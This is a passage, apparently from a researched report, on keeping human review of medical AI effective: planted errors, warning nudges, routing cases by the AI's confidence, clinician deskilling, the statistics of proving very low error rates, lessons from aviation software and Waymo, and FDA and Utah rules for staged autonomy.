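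Each real error still costs more to find as errors become rarer. The bonuses come to 250 over 1,000 tasks, or about 5 per real error caught when the AI's error rate is 10% and 50 when it is 1%.

The model also leaves out wrongful overrides, where a reviewer changes a correct output. Reviewers who can earn 25 for finding a planted error, and lose nothing for a wrongful override, have a reason to change anything that looks doubtful. To counter this, a hospital would also have to score reviewers on correct outputs and deduct pay when they wrongly change one.

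Sentinels, or planted errors, might help even without a bonus, because they make errors less rare. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see about three times as many errors. Airports plant false threats partly for this reason. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, bombs and knives to the scans of passengers' bags, which also gives screeners regular feedback. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

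*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport found 88% of the false threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage. Hit rates on these images predict how well screeners do in covert tests, when people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Planted targets can therefore measure attention. Neither result shows how many threats the screeners would find if the airport stopped planting false ones.

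Fifty-one screeners at the airport rated 600 of the images and judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot fakes can score well without searching properly, and a radiologist with a bonus at stake would be tempted to do the same. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural. But a hospital can reuse only mistakes that someone eventually noticed, so the kinds that reviewers most often miss would be scarce.

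Planting errors is riskier in a hospital than at an airport, because a planted error that a radiologist misses in a real patient's report could affect treatment, while a false gun that a screener misses was never in the bag. In the example above, reviewers of 1,000 reports would miss 10 of the 20 planted errors and, at an AI error rate of 1%, only about 5 real ones. The hospital would triple the number of undetected errors unless its software removed every planted one before releasing the reports. Even then, a radiologist who believed a planted finding of a collapsed lung might already have phoned a surgeon.

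Planting whole cases from past patients is safer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this with 100 mammograms over nine months in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). For a radiologist who signs 100 X-ray reports a day at 160 seconds each, reading two extra cases would take about five minutes. The mammogram experiment shows that a working clinic can plant cases, but not that doing so improves attention, because the researchers deliberately added them too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common.

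### Warning lights

The 2026 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy that doesn't require planting cases in the clinic. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

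The traffic light gives physicians a reason to pay attention and evidence about which recommendations are wrong. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The result also depends on whether the three models detect the errors. The researchers planted these errors, which may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes language models make naturally.

False alarms would become a problem if errors were rare. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 recommendations, of which 1% are wrong, and a warning light turns red for 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, and green for the rest. Physicians would see 80 justified red lights and 495 false ones, and might learn to ignore red lights. The other 20 wrong recommendations would have a reassuring green light. Still, about 14% of the red-light recommendations would be wrong, so physicians who checked them all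 would find errors fairly often.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to have clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they first saw a language model's explanation.

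In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, however, participants who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's recommendation still changed many correct ones to match the failing AI, and did worse than those who saw the recommendation first.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and that an independent second clinician review any disagreement. This could have helped in the heart-sound experiment, where every sound was either normal or abnormal. Whenever a clinician's first answer was right and the AI's recommendation was wrong, the two disagreed, so the rule would have sent the sound to a second clinician.

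The rule also means that the second clinician sees AI errors more often. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the first clinician errs in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 590 cases, with the AI wrong in 95 and the clinician wrong in 495. The second clinician then sees an AI error in about one case in six instead of one in 100. The other 5 AI errors go undetected because the first clinician makes the same mistake. Most of the disagreements come from the first clinician's mistakes, so this arrangement would mainly catch human errors.

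Having a clinician and the AI answer independently takes more staff time, because the first clinician has to do the whole task unaided. In the 12-hospital X-ray study, drafts saved 29 seconds per report, and that saving would probably disappear. The hospital would also have to stop the AI from seeing the clinician's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases, in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first.

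### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The proposal to divide cases by the AI's confidence would save most of that time, because people would read only the uncertain ones. Errors should be more common among those cases, which would also make them easier to catch. But nobody checks the errors the AI makes with confidence. These invented figures for 10,000 cases assume that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they are sent:

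| | AI uncertain | AI confident |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| AI errors | 70 | 30 |
| Errors people catch | 42 | 0 |
| Undetected errors | 28 | 30 |

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If reviewers read only the 1,000 cases routed to them, 58 errors go undetected. If they read all 10,000 and catch only 30% of the errors because errors are so rare, 70 go undetected. Routing can therefore be safer than inattentive review of every case, and it takes a tenth of the readings.

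Now suppose an update removes 50 of the 70 errors in the uncertain cases and none of the 30 confident errors. Reviewers still catch 60% of the errors they see, but the share of all AI errors they catch falls from 42% to 24%. Undetected errors fall from 58 to 38, so patients are safer. However careful the reviewers are, at least 30 errors will go undetected until the AI makes fewer confident errors.

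Confident errors are a problem in medicine. Amoei and colleagues point out that a confidently stated wrong answer reads much like a correct one. In the Norwegian test of the Swedish trial's AI, for example, both versions gave their top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers, though some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening.

Amoei and colleagues would also choose cases for review based on other warning signs, such as citations that don't support the answer, answers that change when the AI runs again, and rare or urgent conditions. These signs could catch some confident errors, but they would not reveal that an AI consistently misses the same fracture on ordinary X-rays. A hospital would therefore still need to check a random sample of the cases that no one would otherwise read.

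Routing also makes disease more common among the cases people read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this higher prevalence may unconsciously shift radiologists' threshold for reporting a cancer. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists will perform the same on selected cases as they did on the full list.

### Readers who make different mistakes

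A second reader can correct an error only by getting the case right, so the best partner for an AI is a person or system that makes mistakes on different cases.

Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which a clinician and an AI each diagnose every case separately. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the AI in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000). The audit has 15, about twice as many, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone.

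The overlap limits how many of the AI's errors the clinician could catch. In the last row of the table, an update removes 45 of the AI's errors, all of which the clinician would have caught.

| | AI errors | Clinician also wrong | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 75 | 7 | 91% |
| Amoei and colleagues' example | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| Same example after the update | 30 | 15 | 50% |

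The update cuts the AI's errors by 60%, but the clinician still misses the same 15. The detection rate therefore falls from 80% to 50%, even though the clinician is as careful as before. Some of the fall in detection that people attribute to complacency could thus occur because the remaining errors are harder to catch. Sentinels and warnings meant to keep clinicians attentive would do little to help them catch these errors.

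Studies of real readers suggest that the overlap between human and AI errors varies. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. That supports pairing an AI with a person. It also casts some doubt on the traffic light in the nudge trial, which used three models to evaluate a fourth. In mammography, however, tumours that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

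A hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems should prefer the one whose errors overlap less with its clinicians' errors, but this overlap is hard to measure. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. In their example, a system and clinician whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits, because passing would require them to share no more than two errors, when seven would be expected by chance. They would pass 60% of 20,000-case audits.

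The difficulty grows as AI improves. If the AI's error rate were 0.5% instead of 7.5%, unrelated errors would coincide in only about one case in 2,100. Amoei and colleagues also want a new audit after every major update. To their knowledge, nobody has published such an audit from a hospital's own cases.

### Losing the skill to check

All of these remedies depend on reviewers recognising an error when they look for it. Reviewers may lose that ability through deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a system that performs the task. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer.

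*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

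The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, fewer than they had found without it months earlier. In randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. The low figure suggests that something else may have reduced detection both with and without AI, although chance could explain the drop from the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison.

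A heavier workload is one possible cause of the fall in detection. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 after, and the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland paused its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could mean that their earlier results were unusually good by chance.

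Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but told The Hospitalist that a drop of this size at several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". Even if they are right, the harm is uncertain. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were few, and the average number found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Sánchez calls the study an early signal.

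A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
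|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But the less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though experience could have hidden a loss there too.

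Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary. On this account, the Polish doctors had grown used to AI's help and searched less carefully without it, which fits Osmani's doubt that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital that uses AI permanently never stops using it, as the Norwegian doctors did in the last phase of their trial.

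A real loss of skill would weaken a sentinel scheme. Suppose reviewers at full effort could catch only 79% of errors instead of all of them, a loss proportional to the Polish decline. The same effort would catch fewer errors and earn fewer bonuses, so reviewers would also make less effort. In Yin and colleagues' model, with sentinels in 2% of tasks and a bonus of 25, the detection rate would fall from 50% to 31%. Raising the bonus to about 40 would restore it.

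Trainees face a different risk. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, use the term "never-skilling" for doctors who start using AI so early that they never learn to reason without it. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose regular assessments with the AI switched off, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. They also propose that trainees make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then explain where the AI might be wrong. Making clinicians answer first could preserve their skill even if it does little to make them resist bad advice, but Vaishya and Vaish don't test their proposal. AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better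 on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

Some doctors reply that medicine can do without certain skills. Oettl and colleagues compare AI to calculators, which freed mathematicians for harder problems. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, he says, they could handle many of those complications without opening it.

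This reply is persuasive when a hospital no longer needs people to do the task or check the result. People rarely redo a calculator's sums, so they lose little safety by forgetting long division. But a radiologist who checks AI-drafted reports needs the same skill that the AI is replacing. Oettl and colleagues themselves expect future doctors to validate AI systems, which they say will require deep medical knowledge. A hospital that relies on review to catch errors therefore has to pay for its doctors to practice without AI, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. If it ends review for a task, it needs that skill only when the AI is unavailable, and a few specialists may be enough to cover those times.

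## How much evidence a very low error rate requires

A hospital that ends human review for a task relies on its estimate of the AI's error rate, and that estimate gets harder to make as the AI improves. If a system errs in 10% of cases, a test on 100 cases will show about ten errors. If it errs in one case in 10,000, the same test will almost certainly show none. But the test would probably also show none for a system that errs in one case in 1,000, so the hospital can't use it to tell the two systems apart.

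### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system gets n test cases right without a single error. The chance that it gets any one case right is 1 − p, where p is its true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

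(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no errors in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A test of 3,000 error-free cases therefore supports an error rate limit of about 1 in 1,000, while a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 error-free cases.

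These numbers are minimums because they assume a test with no errors. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,700 cases. A system's true error rate must also be much lower than the limit for it to have a good chance of completing the test without errors. A system that errs in 1 case in 2,000 would complete 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time, compared with 74% for one that errs in 1 in 10,000.

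Some claims about an accurate system still need little evidence. If clinicians get 5% of cases wrong and an AI gets 1% wrong, about 200 cases will usually be enough to show that the AI is better. Even when the old version's error rate is already known, showing that an update has halved it takes about 1,200 cases if that rate was 1%, but about 120,000 if it was 1 in 10,000. Showing that an AI is better than existing care therefore takes far less evidence than measuring how many patients a very accurate system will harm.

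### Small groups and disputed answers

How often an AI misses a disease can be measured only on patients who have it. By the rule of three, showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of urgent, unexpected collapsed lungs requires testing it on 300 such cases without a miss. The 12-hospital study found 33 in 97,651 X-rays, so collecting 300 at that rate would take almost 890,000 X-rays. A developer can search archives for positive cases instead, but the test will be too easy if the archive contains mostly obvious ones.

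Checking the error rate in each patient group requires even more cases. Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases in a group that makes up 2% of patients. A test of 3,000 consecutive patients would include about 60 from that group, and the AI would get all 60 right 30% of the time. Testing ten groups separately to a limit of 1 error in 1,000 takes 30,000 cases, or 3,000 per group. Even then, if the AI's error rate in every group were exactly at the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one group passed by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 5,300 cases per group.

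The calculation also assumes that the experts' reference answers are correct. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect AI will appear to make 30 errors in 3,000 cases. A panel could re-examine those 30 disagreements and find that the AI was right. But it would not look at cases where the AI and the experts made the same mistake, which could be common if the AI learned from labels by similar experts. And for borderline cases such as Gitau's plasma cells, the panel's answer may be just another opinion.

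### Lessons from aircraft software

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, they estimated that even if bugs were fixed during testing, reaching the target would take at least 45,000 years of testing.

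Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. Medical AI is often like this. At one second per image, a computer could run 300,000 stored X-rays through a model in three and a half days. However, they also pointed out that someone has to determine whether each answer is right. For medical images, this requires experts, whose time is scarce. If three radiologists each read all 300,000 images at 50 an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assumed for mammograms, the work would take 18,000 hours.

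In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude that someone who starts with no other information and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Other evidence helps, but not enough. If a developer's last eight products all met their safety targets, the same kind of reasoning gives a 90% chance that the ninth will, which is encouraging but well short of near certainty about an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

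They also found that fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Frequent faults appear early and engineers fix them first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less.

A fix can also introduce a new, possibly worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the only way to regain confidence is to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. If this were applied strictly, an AI model that changes every three months would need 1.2 million fresh cases a year to keep supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000.

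A developer can check an update with less expert work by running the old and new versions on the same 300,000 images and asking experts to examine only those on which the two disagree. If the versions disagree on 1% of the images, the experts read 3,000. Where the versions agree, the update has not introduced an error. This method would have exposed the 35 cancers in the Norwegian archive that no longer got a second reader under the newer version. But it covers only the kinds of patients in the archive, and a developer who reuses the archive for every update may end up tuning the model to it.

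### What 271 million driverless miles can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to autonomous cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

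The realistic numbers are much larger, since some deaths would occur. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show and, by the same formula, a 50% improvement would take about 1.1 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release.

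Ten years later, paying passengers have made much of this driving possible. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million of the earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

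The total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died after another car hit him. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths. The evidence is strong for injuries but still inconclusive for deaths.

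The driving data also show the problem of small groups. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but warned that the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a regulator who judged the Austin service on the first figure could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

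Updates are also a problem for Waymo, which combines the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. The 82% figure is an average that includes versions no longer on the road. The company relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

All of those miles were on surface streets, so even an excellent record there did not establish that the cars could cope with a closed freeway lane. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Waymo had already paused freeway service in May to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

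### Before release or after it

People draw opposite conclusions from these numbers, and some infer that developers should supply more evidence before release. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the developer of a critical system with a numerical safety target should have to demonstrate rigorously that the system meets it. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, want controlled studies and large clinical trials of AI that works autonomously or hands cases over to doctors. They worry that such systems depend on the AI recognising its own limits, because it is much worse at that than at answering medical exam questions.

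Others infer that only monitored use can supply enough cases, and that waiting for proof would deny patients a better system. Kalra and Paddock called for pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that premarket review of medical AI is necessary but not sufficient, because some faults appear only in use. It would concentrate monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Even Littlewood and Strigini allowed that a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk where people fail often, as they believed surgeons did.

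The two positions are compatible if release happens in stages. A test of 3,000 cases is practical before release and rules out the worst systems. Each later stage can then be about ten times as large as the one before:

| Stage | Cases | Upper limit on the error rate at the start | Expected errors if the rate is at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 3,000 | Unknown | – |
| Limited release | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
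| Wider release | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |

The number of patients exposed grows only as fast as the evidence, so the expected number of errors stays at or below 30 in each stage after the test. If errors appear, the hospital can stop expanding. Thirty errors would be acceptable for this evidence if they were as minor as misplaced commas in reports, but not if they were missed collapsed lungs, so for dangerous errors a doctor should keep reading every image during the early stages. More importantly, the scheme works only if someone finds out about the errors.

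### Errors that leave no record

A missed diagnosis is easier to overlook than a car crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on federal reports of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These details are available because Waymo has to report each crash and describe what happened. A missed collapsed lung produces no such report. The patient may get worse at home and go to a different hospital, where nobody connects the emergency with an X-ray from the week before.

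Hospitals could count how often clinicians correct the AI, but a drop in corrections can mean either that the AI is making fewer errors or that clinicians are catching fewer of them. Suppose radiologists correct 500 of 100,000 drafts one year and 100 of 100,000 the next. The AI's error rate may have fallen from 1% to 0.2% while radiologists kept catching half of the errors, which would leave 100 undetected in the second year. Or the error rate may have stayed at 1% while the share of errors they caught fell from 50% to 10%, which would leave 900.

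Some problems can still be detected when clinicians have stopped checking the AI's results. A sudden fall in the share of X-rays on which the AI reports a fracture suggests that the AI, the scanners or the patients have changed. Later diagnoses can expose earlier misses, though in breast screening this may take two years. Paragon Health Institute proposes that hospitals using the same device share summary data, so that one with unusual results stands out. It also proposes repeating some devices' original premarket tests at lengthening intervals. This takes little work because the correct answers are already known, and it would reveal a change in the AI, but not in the patients, because the test data are old.

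An error count is also of little use without the number of cases the AI handled. IIHS could calculate a reliable crash rate only for Waymo, because the other driverless-car companies had not provided their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor driverless fleets continuously as they expand, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

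Evidence that was sound when researchers collected it may no longer apply if patients or equipment change. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. For example, in a 2021 study cited by Paragon Health Institute, a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did substantially worse in hospitalised patients than its developer had reported.

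Suppose an AI errs on 0.1% of a hospital's images. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces a fifth of its images, and the AI errs on 1% of those, the overall error rate almost triples, to 0.28%. An error-free record of 300,000 images from the old scanners would not have ruled this out, so the hospital would need to test the AI on images from the new one.

### Random audits

A random audit does not rely on anyone noticing an error. The hospital picks finished reports at random, and experts who have not seen the AI's output work out the right answer for each. In the example with 100 corrections, an audit of 3,000 finished reports would find about 3 errors if the AI had improved and about 27 if the radiologists had stopped catching its mistakes. If the auditors also check the AI's original drafts, they can estimate the AI's error rate and the radiologists' detection rate separately.

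One radiologist would need about 158 hours to read 3,000 images at the 189 seconds that reports took without AI in the 12-hospital study, and a hospital could spread this work over the year. If the rate of undetected errors rose to 0.5%, a hospital auditing 100 cases a week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within six weeks. Finding one error would justify auditing more cases, but it would not prove that the rate had risen, because a rate of 0.1% would also produce at least one error in six weeks 45% of the time.

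Audits can't confirm a very low error rate in a single hospital, because showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 error-free cases. A hundred hospitals could reach that number together by auditing 3,000 cases each, but the result would apply only to their average error rate. Each hospital's own cases would show only that its rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The auditors also have to be independent of the AI. The Nottingham mammogram readers caught 39% of errors when they could see the AI's answer and 71% when they could not. If auditors caught errors at the same rates, finding none in 3,000 reports would support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1 in 390 if they saw the AI's answer and 1 in 710 if they did not. Biopsies, later scans and the patient's later health can reveal errors that even careful readers miss. But doctors order biopsies and scans mostly for patients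 they already suspect are ill, so a hospital that audits only those patients will miss errors in people whom both the AI and the doctor cleared.

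## What regulators and courts now require

Most current rules for medical AI depend on what the software does and how independently it acts, so a system doesn't face looser requirements just because it makes fewer errors. One exception is Utah, which began a trial of AI prescription renewals in January 2026. Its contract with the developer reduces doctors' review as the system builds a track record.

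### Federal rules in the United States

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Human review thus replaces evidence submitted before use. Whether software meets the review condition depends on what its developer intends, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Congress created the exemption in a 2016 law, so the FDA can interpret the condition but can't remove it.

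The new guidance relaxed the condition that exempt software offer a list of treatment options. The FDA will now tolerate a program that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the remaining conditions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This change may encourage doctors to defer to the software, because they have to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation without comparing it with anything.

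The FDA has moved its restriction on urgent decisions into the condition that clinicians be able to review the software's advice independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that a clinician who must act at once may be unable to check the basis for the advice. The FDA didn't define which decisions are urgent enough for the restriction to apply. According to the National Law Review, it will also consider how automated the software is. The review condition therefore becomes harder to meet as autonomy and time pressure increase. Accuracy doesn't affect it, so a program that is almost always right still needs FDA clearance if clinicians can't check its reasoning.

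The condition concerns what clinicians are able to do, whether or not they do it. A program so accurate that nobody reads its explanations any more can stay exempt as long as it still provides them and the developer still intends clinicians to use them.

Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption. Most of it reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a developer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. That December, the agency opened for comment a petition asking it to stop requiring repeated 510(k) reviews for four types of device that detect, diagnose or prioritise suspected disease.

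Under the proposal in Harrison.ai's petition, a manufacturer that already had a clearance could release further products of the same type without a new review if it monitored them in use, trained users and told them more about the product. The American College of Radiology notes that the conditions also limited which sites could receive the product. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company's argument is that requiring evidence before use does harm by delaying useful products.

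The FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices on April 1, 2026, citing differences in performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also held that earlier clearances of similar devices don't remove the need to review new ones. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation about a developer's past successes supports this. The radiologists' society RSNA had also opposed the exemption, calling it "inadequate and potentially harmful", although it accepted that the petition identified real problems.

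The refusal settled the matter only for these four types of device. Four months later, the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raised the possibility of a similar exchange.

A third federal decision allows software to act without a doctor approving each step. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to the FDA's decision summary, a clinician first chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The app then calculates each instruction within those settings.

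This limits the app's tasks. The clinician reviews the plan instead of every dose, and the maximum caps how large an overdose the app can recommend. In the harm formula, the cap reduces severity, *s*, without relying on anyone to catch an error. But a dose below the maximum can still be too high for a patient who has barely eaten. Innolitics points out that UpDoc's calculations follow fixed rules, so the same settings and readings always produce the same dose. The clearance is therefore weak precedent for letting a language model adjust insulin, however accurate the model becomes.

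### Utah's prescription trials

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every AI prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

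As written, the contract ties these stages to the number of patients. It lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the AI must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before the next begins. The policy office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule" and that each move needs the office's approval.

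Later agreements include the missing scores. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's AI chooses a first treatment for acne from a short list of creams and gels. The table combines the official terms with details of the Nolla agreement from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

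| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians check everything before it is issued | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

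Nolla must also miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that require the AI to hand the patient to a doctor.

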